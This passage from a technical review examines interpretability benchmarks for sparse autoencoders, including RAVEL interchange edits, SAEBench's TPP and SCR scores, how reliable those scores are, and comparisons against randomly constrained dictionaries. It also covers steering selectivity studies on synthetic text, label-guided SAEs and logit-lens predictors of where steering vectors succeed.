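RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Its 3,552 cities each have a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Huang and colleagues generally keep only questions that the model answers correctly before any edit, so a wrong answer afterwards is probably due to the edit rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

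The edit is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the activations from one input into another. Moving Paris to Japan takes four steps.

1. Choose the part of the activations that seems to encode a city's country, such as a set of SAE features.
2. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the values of those features.
3. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of", with Tokyo's values in place of the original ones. The answer should change from "France" to "Japan".
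4. Make the same replacement in questions about other attributes, such as "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

A steering vector with a large multiplier can push activations to values that no input would produce. An interchange intervention avoids this for the part it edits because it takes the new values from a run on a real input.

Two scores describe the result, and RAVEL averages them into a third:

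Cause = share of questions about the target attribute that now get the other city's answer

Iso = share of questions about the other attributes that keep their original answer, averaged over those attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Suppose an edit aimed at the country produces the following answers about Paris. The answers after the edit are invented.

| Attribute | Before | After | Wanted | Result |
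|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan | Success for Cause |
| Language | French | French | French | Success for Iso |
| Latitude | 49° | 49° | 49° | Success for Iso |
| Longitude | 2° | 2° | 2° | Success for Iso |
| Time zone | Paris | Tokyo | Paris | Failure for Iso |
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Europe | Failure for Iso |

Cause is 1, Iso is 3/5 = 0.6, and the Disentangle score is 0.8. A full evaluation averages these scores over many cities and questions, using each attribute in turn as the target.

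It is debatable whether the continent result is a failure. A country determines its continent, so a model that inferred the continent from the edited country would answer "Asia" and lose points for being consistent. By the standard of causal separability, continent shouldn't count as an off-target concept when country is the target. Huang and colleagues deliberately included attributes with different degrees of association, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible for any edit to reach 1 on both scores. They would treat such a limit as information about how the model's knowledge is structured.

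The average also hides a good deal. Ignoring attributes that two cities happen to share, some simple edits would score as follows.

| Edit | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the country | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Makes every answer wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

General damage lowers both of RAVEL's scores. This is an advantage over the EEG measure, on which a broadly damaging edit and an edit with no effect could both score near zero. But a Disentangle score of 0.5 could come from an edit that does nothing or from one that replaces the whole city, and only the separate scores can distinguish the two.

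RAVEL also scores only the model's top answer. If an edit raised the probability of "Japanese" from 1% to 45% while "French" stayed ahead at 50%, Iso would count the language as unchanged.

### From comparing methods to ranking dictionaries

Huang and colleagues used RAVEL to compare ways of finding an attribute in Llama 2 7B. The best was a supervised method that learns a subspace of the activations by training to change the target attribute and preserve the others at the same time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used the test to compare SAEs in *SAEBench*, a benchmark with eight metrics that they applied to more than 200 SAEs.

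The two versions choose SAE features differently. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the attribute from the features and kept those with large weights. SAEBench trains a binary mask on the editing task itself, and the mask determines whether to replace each feature's value for Paris with its value for Tokyo. This finds features that change the answer more directly, because a classifier can read a city's country from a feature that doesn't affect what the model says about it.

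But the mask can be very large. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran the city-country test on three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. The masks selected 2,828, 3,654 and 12,900 features, the last being a fifth of the dictionary. Many of these features were rarely active, but 1,167, 1,750 and 7,715 features in the respective masks were active in at least eight contexts. A high score on SAEBench's version of RAVEL therefore shows that some set of features can change the country selectively, but not that the dictionary has a "country" feature.

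Karvonen and colleagues wanted a stricter test of whether a small group of features holds a concept. They point out that steering a few important features can change a model's behaviour even when many others also represent the concept. Setting features to zero removes the concept completely only if the experimenter has found every feature that represents it. SAEBench has two scores based on this kind of removal.

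Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with several classes from one category, such as four professions in a collection of short biographies. The experimenter trains a probe for each profession, finds the *N* features that matter most to one of the probes, and sets them to zero. The score is the accuracy this probe loses minus the average accuracy the other probes lose. If the nurse probe's accuracy falls by 0.20 and the others' by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.05, the score for nurses is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. The final score is the average over all the professions.

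Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe. Suppose a training set contains only male doctors and female nurses. A probe trained to recognise doctors can then rely on gender, and it will make mistakes on a balanced test set. The experimenter sets the *N* features most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before).

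With an accuracy of 0.75 in the edited case, 0.65 in the biased case and 0.90 in the unbiased case, the score is (0.75 − 0.65) / (0.90 − 0.65) = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4.

| Score | What it rewards | Off-target change that lowers it | Off-target change that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | A new answer about one attribute | Changed answers about the same entity's other attributes | Changes too small to alter the top answer |
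| TPP | Loss of one class only | Loss of other classes in the same category | Changes outside the category, such as gender |
| SCR | Removal of an unwanted attribute from a probe | Damage to the attribute that the probe should detect | Changes in every other concept |

TPP and SCR take little compute because they use stored activations and don't run the language model again. For the same reason, they measure what probes can detect at one layer and don't directly measure the model's answers. As with the EEG score, a TPP score near zero can mean either general damage or no effect.

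These scores affect which dictionaries researchers build. In the main comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs, whose features form nested dictionaries that must each work without the rest, scored best on RAVEL, TPP and SCR but did slightly worse on traditional measures such as reconstruction. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how reliable the three scores are.

### Scoring the same dictionary again

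Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first scored one SAE five times, changing only the random seed. The SAE had about 65,000 features and came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Because the SAE stayed the same, any difference between the scores was noise.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
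| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% |
| RAVEL, Iso | 0.736 | 0.018 | 2.5% |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% |
| TPP, 10 features removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% |

Chanin calculates that if two dictionaries are each scored once on TPP with 50 features removed, their scores must differ by 0.083 for the difference to be statistically reliable. That is nearly as large as the score. For RAVEL's Disentangle score, a difference of 0.004 is enough.

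The Disentangle score is stable partly because two errors cancel out. If Cause and Iso varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, not 0.001. They must therefore have moved in opposite directions, meaning that runs that changed the country more often also disturbed the other attributes more. Each newly trained mask seems to strike a slightly different balance between target and off-target change, which the average hides. Iso is the relevant score for anyone who needs to keep off-target change below a fixed limit, but it is much less repeatable than Disentangle.

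Chanin next followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 50 or more features removed, TPP and SCR fell in all four SAEs as training went on. With 10 removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, TPP rose but SCR still fell in two of the four. RAVEL's Disentangle score rose throughout. The falling scores are more likely due to a fault in TPP and SCR than to worse SAEs, because reconstruction and the more reliable probing scores improved over the same period. This isn't proof, since longer training could in principle make a dictionary worse at separating concepts.

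A test on artificial data gives more direct evidence, because the right answer is known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 features, on activations built from 16,384 known directions. He also built an "oracle" dictionary with the 4,096 most frequent true directions and their exact values. He ranked the trained SAEs by how closely their directions matched the true ones, and compared this with their ranking by benchmark score. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings agree completely.

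| Features removed | Correlation of TPP with true quality | Correlation of SCR with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.03 | +0.65 |
| 100 | +0.46 | −0.15 |
| 500 | +0.60 | −0.64 |

At the standard setting of 10 removed features, TPP did not indicate quality. SCR did better, but it still ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two features for the unwanted attribute, so removing ten also deletes unrelated features. Removing more features would penalise good dictionaries more, which fits the negative correlations further down the column.

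The TPP results are harder to explain because, with 500 features removed, the score fell during training on the real model but rose with quality on the artificial data. Chanin recommends against using either score. The experiment can't assess RAVEL, which requires a real language model and facts that model has learned.

All three scores do fall when a dictionary is badly broken. Chanin shuffled the directions of a trained SAE, so that each feature wrote in the wrong direction. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but this drop is less certain because the first figure had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs. An SAE with entirely random weights scored about the same as the shuffled one. The shuffled and random SAEs both had RAVEL scores well below 0.5, the score for an edit that does nothing, so both must have damaged the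 model's answers in general.

### Dictionaries with partly random features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline that is harder to beat than an untrained dictionary. It fixes one part of an SAE at random values and trains the rest as usual. If a high RAVEL score depends on features that the SAE has learned from the model, these restricted versions should score much lower than a normal SAE.

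Some versions kept every feature's direction fixed at its random starting point. Others fixed the encoder weights, which determine which inputs activate each feature. In a milder version, called soft-frozen, directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, including two versions with stricter limits on how far the directions could turn.

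| Dictionary | RAVEL, Disentangle | Variance of activations explained |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.852 |
| Directions within 37° of random start (cosine 0.8) | 0.728 | 0.785 |
| Directions within 26° (cosine 0.9) | 0.712 | 0.734 |
| Directions within 18° (cosine 0.95) | 0.681 | 0.691 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.562 | 0.430 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.641 | 0.475 |

The soft-frozen dictionary scored about the same on RAVEL as the fully trained one (0.73 versus 0.72). A second SAE design gave similar results (0.739 versus 0.722). A researcher could not tell from these scores alone which dictionary had been free to learn its directions.

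But the match is imprecise. The standard deviations over three seeds were 0.049 for the trained dictionary and 0.038 for the soft-frozen one, so the true scores could differ by about 0.1 in either direction. These spreads are far larger than the 0.001 that Chanin found when scoring one dictionary repeatedly, perhaps because they include differences between training runs.

The soft-frozen directions are also less random than the name suggests. Shi and colleagues describe them as barely moving from their initial values, but a 37-degree turn can take a direction from perpendicular to a concept to a cosine of 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has almost no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any given concept direction. That rules out close alignment but not partial alignment, which may be enough for an edit involving thousands of features.

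The RAVEL score declines as the limit on how far the directions can move tightens, and it drops sharply when they can't move at all. Learned directions therefore seem to contribute to the score at this layer. But part of the drop may be due to poor reconstruction, since a dictionary that explains only 43% of the variance rebuilds activations inaccurately, which can lead to wrong answers whatever the features represent.

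At the other two sites, all the dictionaries had similar RAVEL scores. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the restricted versions scored between 0.491 and 0.509. In layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE scored 0.533 and the restricted versions scored between 0.482 and 0.519. These scores are so close to 0.5 that most edits probably either did very little or changed nearly everything about the city. The similar scores are poor evidence that random features are as good as learned ones, because the trained features didn't pass the test either.

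Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with restricted versions 30 times, across three sites and two SAE designs. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 21 on a task that reads a concept from a single feature. On RAVEL, it did significantly better in 20, all against versions with a fully fixed part rather than the soft-frozen version.

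### What a selective edit is evidence for

A selective edit is evidence about the language model even if the dictionary used to make it is partly random. If swapping features changes "France" to "Japan" and leaves "French" unchanged, then the activations at that layer allow the two attributes to change separately. In terms of the three verdicts, the country is selectively steerable with respect to the attributes tested.

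Conclusions about the SAE itself are much less well supported. SAEBench's mask learns from examples of successful edits which of thousands of features to swap. Even if the features' directions are partly random, the mask has plenty of them to combine into an edit. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder similarly learns to select useful combinations from a random dictionary, although they don't claim to have confirmed this. In either case, a repeatable and selective result could come from the search for features rather than from what the individual features mean.

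The random-order baseline in the EEG study can't settle this, because it uses the trained dictionary throughout. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training restricted dictionaries alongside every new SAE, on the same data and with several seeds, and comparing them on each metric separately. Limiting the number of features in the mask would make the comparison more informative. If a trained dictionary could make the model place Paris in Japan with ten features and a partly random one needed a thousand, that would be good evidence that training had gathered the concept into a few features, even if both scored 0.72 without the limit.

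Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time in many different contexts and recorded how the scores of the possible next tokens changed. Few features had the same effect in every context. Features selected by the country mask had more consistent effects than those involved in copying or rule-following, but their effects still usually varied along several directions. A feature from a successful mask is therefore not necessarily a dependable steering vector and needs to be tested separately.

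A low score is also hard to interpret, because the cause may be the model, the SAE or the mask. Huang and colleagues' supervised subspace method helps to distinguish these causes. If it can change a city's country without changing the city's other attributes at a layer where an SAE can't, then the SAE or its mask caused the low score, and the score isn't evidence that the model entangles those attributes.

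## Text with known concepts: separate features that still interfere when steered

A city's country and language are associated in the real world, so if steering one changes the other, the effect may only reflect that association. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by generating text in which they controlled how often two concepts occur together. They trained SAEs on a language model's activations for this text, then steered one concept at a time and measured how the others changed.

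### Sentences with adjustable correlations

The sentences come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of sentence-building rules that each apply with a known probability. Every sentence has labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The training set has 382,884 sentences and the test set has 1,007.

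In the basic version, the four concepts vary independently. To create a correlation, the team makes positive sentences more common among those about science and leaves the other domains unchanged. The correlation ρ between "science" and "positive" is set to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Only the text used to train the SAEs and probes changes, while the language model stays the same, so any increase in interference as ρ rises would have to come from the SAEs' training text.

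The team used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and compared four kinds of SAE. ReLU SAEs are trained with a penalty on active features, while Top-K SAEs keep only the 128 largest values. SpADE SAEs activate features based on distance, which suits concepts with irregular shapes. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) work on the difference between the activations of two sentences. For comparison, the team also scored public SAEs trained on ordinary text, an SAE with random weights, single neurons, and linear probes. Some probes were sparse, meaning they could use only a fixed number of inputs.

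### Scoring features without steering them

The study starts with measures that involve no edit. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each concept with the feature whose activation correlates with it most strongly in the training data. It then averages these correlations over the test sentences:

MCC = (1/*n*) × Σ correlation(best feature for concept *j*, concept *j*).

For a concept with several values, such as sentiment, the team first averages over the values. The concepts vary independently in the test set. This matters because *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that MCC approaches 1 when concepts are highly correlated, even if the features still mix them.

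The team used four scores from the DCI-ES family. Two of them, disentanglement and completeness, are computed from a table showing how much a probe relies on each feature (row) to predict each concept (column). Disentanglement is 1 if every feature matters for only one concept, and completeness is 1 if every concept depends on only one feature. Both equal 1 − *H*, where *H* is the entropy (how evenly the values are spread, scaled from 0 to 1) of a row for disentanglement and of a column for completeness. Informativeness is the accuracy of a probe that uses all the features, and explicitness is high if a very simple probe is enough to predict the concepts.

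Suppose half of all sentences are in the past tense and, independently, half are about science. Feature 1 is active in half of the past-tense sentences and feature 2 in the other half. Features 3 and 4 divide the science sentences in the same way.

| Feature | Importance for past tense | Importance for science |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

Disentanglement is a perfect 1 because no feature represents two concepts. Informativeness is also 1, since features 1 and 2 together identify every past-tense sentence. Completeness is only 0.5, and the MCC is 0.58 because the best single feature for a concept misses half of that concept's sentences.

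The trained SAEs showed much the same pattern. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high, completeness was low, and the MCC was far below 1. Sparse probes improved little beyond about ten SAE features per concept, except with ReLU SAEs, where they kept improving. Ordinary probes had the highest MCC by a wide margin. Correlations of up to 0.5 in the training text did little harm to the probes or the SpADE SAEs, and the SSAEs did not degrade much until the correlation reached 1.

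However, *Who Guards the Guardians?* also finds that the disentanglement score can be too high for features that mix concepts when there are more features than concepts. An SAE has thousands of features and this dataset has 11 concept values, so a high score here may overstate how separate the features are.

### Two scores for steering

To steer a concept, the team fixes one feature at a multiple α of the highest value it reached in the training data:

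*h*′ = decode(features with *z*ᵢ = α × max *z*ᵢ) + [*h* − decode(original features)].

The term in square brackets restores what the SAE failed to reconstruct, so this error doesn't add to the edit. The main test uses α = 5. Final-layer probes trained on uncorrelated text then measure how each concept has changed.

Write Δ(*j* | *i*) for the change in the log-probability of concept value *j* when the experimenter steers with the feature for value *i*. The two scores are

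Independence(*i*) = |Δ(*i* | *i*)| / Σ |Δ(*i* | *j*)|

Selectivity(*i*) = |Δ(*i* | *i*)| / Σ |Δ(*j* | *i*)|,

where both sums run over the values *j* of other concepts. Steering towards news has to make science less likely, so other values of the same concept don't count. Selectivity is high when a feature changes little besides its own concept. Independence is high when other features leave that concept alone.

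In this invented example, each row shows the effects of steering one feature.

| Feature steered | Change in past tense | Change in positive | Change in science | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Positive | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Science | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **Independence** | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.9 | |

Steering the science feature also raises positive sentiment by 1.6, so the science feature has low selectivity and the positive concept has low independence. Steering the positive feature raises science by only 0.4. Because the effects differ in size, selectivity and independence have to be scored separately.

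Mueller and colleagues report the following averages, with the highest single score in brackets.

| Model and SAE | Selectivity, ρ = 0.1 | Selectivity, ρ = 0.9 | Independence, ρ = 0.1 | Independence, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.30 (0.50) |
| Pythia, Top-K | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.36 (1.00) |
| Pythia, SSAE | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.42 (1.41) |
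| Gemma, ReLU | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Gemma, Top-K | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.33 (0.76) |
| Gemma, SSAE | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.21 (0.51) |

Steering raised the target concept but usually changed several others too. At a selectivity of 0.30, the off-target changes add up to 3.3 times the target change. That total covers seven to nine off-target values, depending on the target, so the average off-target value changes 37% to 48% as much as the target. An edit that changed everything equally would have a selectivity of 0.11 to 0.14. The typical feature therefore favours its own concept, but far less than its high disentanglement would suggest.

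The scores also exaggerate the interference somewhat. The probabilities of active and passive voice add up to 1, so a single shift between them enters the sum twice. When a sentence is already in the past tense, the probability of past tense is close to 1 and steering towards it can hardly raise it, but the probabilities of off-target values can still fall a long way. The sum also grows with every concept added to the test, so scores from studies with different numbers of concepts aren't comparable.

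### Effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once, one for the target concept and one for an unrelated concept. They call the two features disjoint if the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects:

Δ(*i* | *i* and *j* together) = Δ(*i* | *i*) + Δ(*i* | *j*).

The team tested this by comparing predicted and measured effects at several steering strengths. Across 24 combinations of SAE, model, correlation and target concept, R² (the share of variation that the prediction accounts for) was never below 0.93 and was usually 1.00. The team concludes that the features act on separate subspaces, meaning separate sets of directions in activation space, but that this does not guarantee independence.

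Steering one feature can change a separate one because, as Hoang and colleagues point out, a feature's direction doesn't determine how later layers pass on the edit. Suppose science and positive sentiment have perpendicular directions in the middle layer, and a later layer copies both but also adds half of the science reading to the positive reading, perhaps because the model was trained on text that mostly praises discoveries.

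| Edit in the middle layer | Science at the end | Positive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Science + 2 | +2 | +1 |
| Positive + 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Both | +2 | +3 |

The joint effect on positive sentiment is 3, the sum of the separate effects of 1 and 2, so the features are disjoint. They aren't independent, because steering science always makes the text more positive. The joint effect could differ from the sum if, for example, a later layer had a unit that responded only to science and praise together, since the joint edit would activate it and neither single edit would.

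However, additive effects don't show that the directions are separate. The directions A and B from earlier have a cosine of 0.6, so adding 2 units of A moves the reading along B by 1.2. Adding 2 units of B moves it by 2, and adding both moves it by 3.2. The effects add exactly even though the directions overlap. Any two edits pass this test if everything after the edit is linear. The high R² is good evidence that the edits rarely interact, but showing that the subspaces are separate requires comparing the directions themselves.

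For the SSAEs, the result was certain in advance because the team trained them on the final layer, where the scoring probes also read the activations. A linear probe's output before its conversion to a probability is a weighted sum of activations, so the effects of two edits at that layer must add. R² can also be high despite modest interactions, because most of the variation across strengths comes from the target feature's own effect, which is part of both the prediction and the measurement.

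An experimenter can predict additive side effects and cancel them. In the table above, combining science + 2 with positive − 1 gives +2 for science and 0 for positive. A concept that looks entangled when steered with one feature may therefore be possible to steer selectively with two.

### Where the interference comes from

Mueller and colleagues attribute the interference mainly to the features. They argue that the model itself can separate the concepts, because each probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others. But the chance accuracy on other concepts adds little evidence. If tense is independent of domain, a probe that identifies the past tense perfectly must be at chance on domain. It could still respond to an edit that pushes the activations along a direction that rarely varies in normal text.

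The study compares SAEs with probes at reading concepts, but it reports steering scores for only three kinds of SAE. As with the city edits, a comparison with supervised steering would be more informative. The team could steer with the middle-layer probes' directions, or with difference-of-means vectors, and compute the same two scores. If those edits interfered as much as the SAE edits, the likely cause would be the model's later layers or the scoring probes.

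No later layer comes between an SSAE edit and the probes, so mixing in later layers can't explain why average SSAE selectivity was only between 0.25 and 0.33 in three of the four settings. The features' directions must overlap with the directions that the off-target probes use. For ReLU and Top-K SAEs, which edit the middle layer, both explanations remain possible.

Correlated training text seems to matter little, since the average scores at ρ = 0.9 were mostly equal to or higher than those at 0.1. These averages could miss an effect because the correlation involves only 2 of the 11 concept values, but the full grid of effects showed no clear change either. In the paper's sample texts, steering one concept seemed to bring in the other only at ρ = 1. When the team steered Gemma towards science with an SAE trained on uncorrelated text, it continued "Once upon a time" with a girl who had a rare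 genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on fully correlated text, it wrote about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition.

Some of these dictionaries are unusual, which limits how far the results generalise. The ReLU SAEs had 45% to 50% of their features active at once, compared with less than 1% for the public SAEs. Training such a dense dictionary puts little pressure on features to specialise. Density can't fully explain the steering scores, though, because the Top-K SAEs were much sparser and scored about the same. However, the Top-K SAEs for Gemma explained only 73% to 78% of the variance in the activations. The team didn't report steering scores for the public SAEs, which other researchers use most.

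Steering with a single feature is another likely cause of the interference. If a concept is spread over about ten features, the strongest one may represent only part of it, such as praise in news reports, and steering strongly with that feature would also make the text more like a news report. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining similar features steers better than the usual selection. This supports using more than one feature, although better steering of the target doesn't prove better selectivity.

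The choice of feature also affects the results of steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that detect a concept in the input from features that affect the output, so Mueller and colleagues tried two selection rules. One picks the feature that correlates most with the concept, and the other picks the feature with the largest estimated effect on the final-layer probe. The second rule produced much larger changes but slightly lower selectivity. Neither rule penalises a feature for affecting other concepts, so a rule that did might find more selective features in the same dictionary.

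Finally, a strength of 5 sets a feature to five times the highest value it reached in training, and the study gives no independence or selectivity scores for weaker edits. This probably makes little difference for SSAEs, because a longer edit at the final layer scales the changes in the probes' outputs for target and off-target concepts by the same factor, at least before those outputs become probabilities. In the middle layer, a strong edit could cause damage that a weaker one would avoid. The same multiplier also doesn't suit every feature. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that the amount of steering a feature needs depends partly on how many other features point in similar directions, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value, so some features may have received far more steering than they needed.

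The study has no separate test of general ability, so it can't show whether the wider changes come with damage to the text. The samples from Pythia are little help because its steered text repeated "of the process", but its unsteered text already repeated "the one who is". These results support a verdict of "encoded but entangled" for edits to one feature at this strength. They don't show whether a better edit could separate the same concepts.

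### Training features to hold one concept

Several methods use labels to give each concept its own feature during training instead of searching for one afterwards. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called a guided SAE (G-SAE). A feature is monosemantic if it represents exactly one concept. G-SAE reserves one feature for each labelled concept and adds a training penalty when that feature's value, between 0 and 1, differs from the label.

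Their feature monosemanticity score (FMS) combines three quantities:

FMS = accuracy of the best feature × (local + global) / 2.

The local term is twice the accuracy lost when the experimenter removes the best feature and has to use the next best. The global term is 1 minus the average accuracy gained by adding more features. In Llama-3-8B, the average score was 0.27 for an ordinary SAE and 0.52 for G-SAE, and the ordinary SAE needed 41 features to match the accuracy G-SAE reached with one. If no feature predicted the concept better than chance, the score would still be 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25, so the ratio of the two scores doesn't support the team's description of the increase as roughly a doubling of monosemanticity.

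The gain in steering was smaller. Härle and colleagues measured success as the average of two scores, one for the target concept and one for grammar and coherence. DiffVec, in the table, is a steering-vector method that doesn't use an SAE.

| Goal | No steering | DiffVec | Ordinary SAE | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic text | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
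| Both at once | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Fewer privacy violations | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

G-SAE beat the ordinary SAE by 0.02 to 0.08. The language-quality score would reveal some kinds of general damage, but the measure would not detect an off-target change, such as text becoming more formal as it becomes less toxic. The results therefore show that G-SAE steered the target better, but they don't test selectivity in Mueller and colleagues' sense.

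In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried a more demanding task, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned on questions about 1,000 invented people. The questions covered six types of fact, such as birth date and university. They first trained an SAE without labels, then trained it further so that each type of fact had its own feature. A penalty discouraged correlations between these six features and the 10,000 others. By editing the six features, they could swap one type of fact for another 94.8% of the time.

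The ordinary SAE in that study had a mutual information gap of 0.000. This score measures how much more informative the best feature for a concept is than the second-best, so it is near zero when several features are equally informative. This result is compatible with the high disentanglement that Mueller and colleagues found. If ten features all respond only to birth dates, each serves a single concept, but none is clearly more informative than the others.

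Yang and colleagues caution that the training produces the one-to-one match, so the match doesn't necessarily reflect how the model organises its knowledge. As with the city edits, the successful swaps are still evidence about the model itself, at least after fine-tuning on this narrow task.

Another option is to train for steering directly. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for user-chosen concepts in images. It feeds the rebuilt activations back into the encoder, which detects concepts, so that the decoder learns to represent each concept in a form the encoder can recover. This brings training closer to the intended use, but checking the rebuilt activations still can't show how later layers will use them.

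SSAEs are designed to learn one concept per feature without labels. In *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) start from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. If each concept has its own direction, the difference between a pair's activation vectors is a sum of the directions for the concepts that changed. Many dictionaries can reproduce these sums perfectly, but in some of them each learned vector is a blend, for example 0.8 of "French" and 0.6 of "female", and steering with it changes both. The team proves that requiring as few active features as possible rules out these blends if the concepts are linear, their directions don't duplicate one another, and the pairs are varied enough. In particular, no two concepts may always change together.

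Joshi and colleagues' own tests with Llama-3.1-8B support the theory only indirectly. The true concept values in that model are unknown, so the team computed the MCC between training runs with different random starts. On the hardest dataset, with 135 concepts, the MCC was 0.91 for SSAEs and 0.66 for an autoencoder without the sparsity requirement. The runs found similar features, but these may not match the concepts. For steering, the team measured how closely edited activations resembled those of the target text, but did not generate any new text.

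Mueller and colleagues' experiment therefore tests more directly whether SSAE features can be steered separately. In Pythia, SSAEs had the highest average selectivity of any method at ρ = 0.9 (0.62), but only 0.33 at ρ = 0.1. In Gemma they scored 0.30 and 0.25, about the same as the other SAEs. These results don't refute the proof, since the text pairs or the model may not meet its conditions, but they give little reason to expect SSAEs to steer selectively in practice.

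## Concepts that can be read but do not respond to steering

The edits that Mueller and colleagues tested usually raised several other concepts along with the target. An edit can also have almost no effect, even when a probe reads the concept well. The experimenter steers along the concept, and the model's answers stay the same. Such a concept is encoded but does not respond to that edit. It falls outside the three verdicts, as do the phrase starts that BERT encoded but did not use.

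### Reading an answer before the model has finished

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for a measurement that predicts where steering will work. The main tests used Gemma-2-2B and five families of short prompts with one-token answers.

A language model's last step turns its final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. Billa's first measure, which needs no training, is

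*A*_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the logit lens at layer ℓ ranks the correct answer first.

For the second measure, *A*_mlp, a small nonlinear network learns a correction to the activations, and the lens then applies the same output step to the corrected version. If *A*_mlp is high and *A*_lin is low, the layer holds the answer in a form that the output step can't use yet.

Billa's steering vector is the mean activation on prompts with one particular answer, such as "November", minus the mean activation on all other prompts in the family. Billa added this vector to the activations on the other prompts and measured how much the probability of "November" rose.

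| Family | Example | Best *A*_mlp | Best *A*_lin (layer) | Rise when steering at layer 13 | Rise at the layer with the best *A*_lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | 0.954 | 0.711 (24) | 0.000 | 0.157 |
| Arithmetic | "2 + 5 =" | 0.904 | 0.686 (23) | 0.006 | 0.239 |
| Word change | "The opposite of hot is" | 0.647 | 0.512 (24) | 0.000 | 0.386 |
| Analogy | "hot is to cold as big is to" | 0.629 | 0.451 (24) | 0.000 | 0.191 |
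| Geography | "Paris is the capital of" | 1.000 | 0.280 (25) | 0.000 | 0.003 |

*A*_lin was zero in layers 0 to 15 for all five families and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, had almost no effect. Geography responded to steering at layer 22 but not at layer 25, the last layer. In a separate test, a vector from "London" to "Paris" had no effect at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

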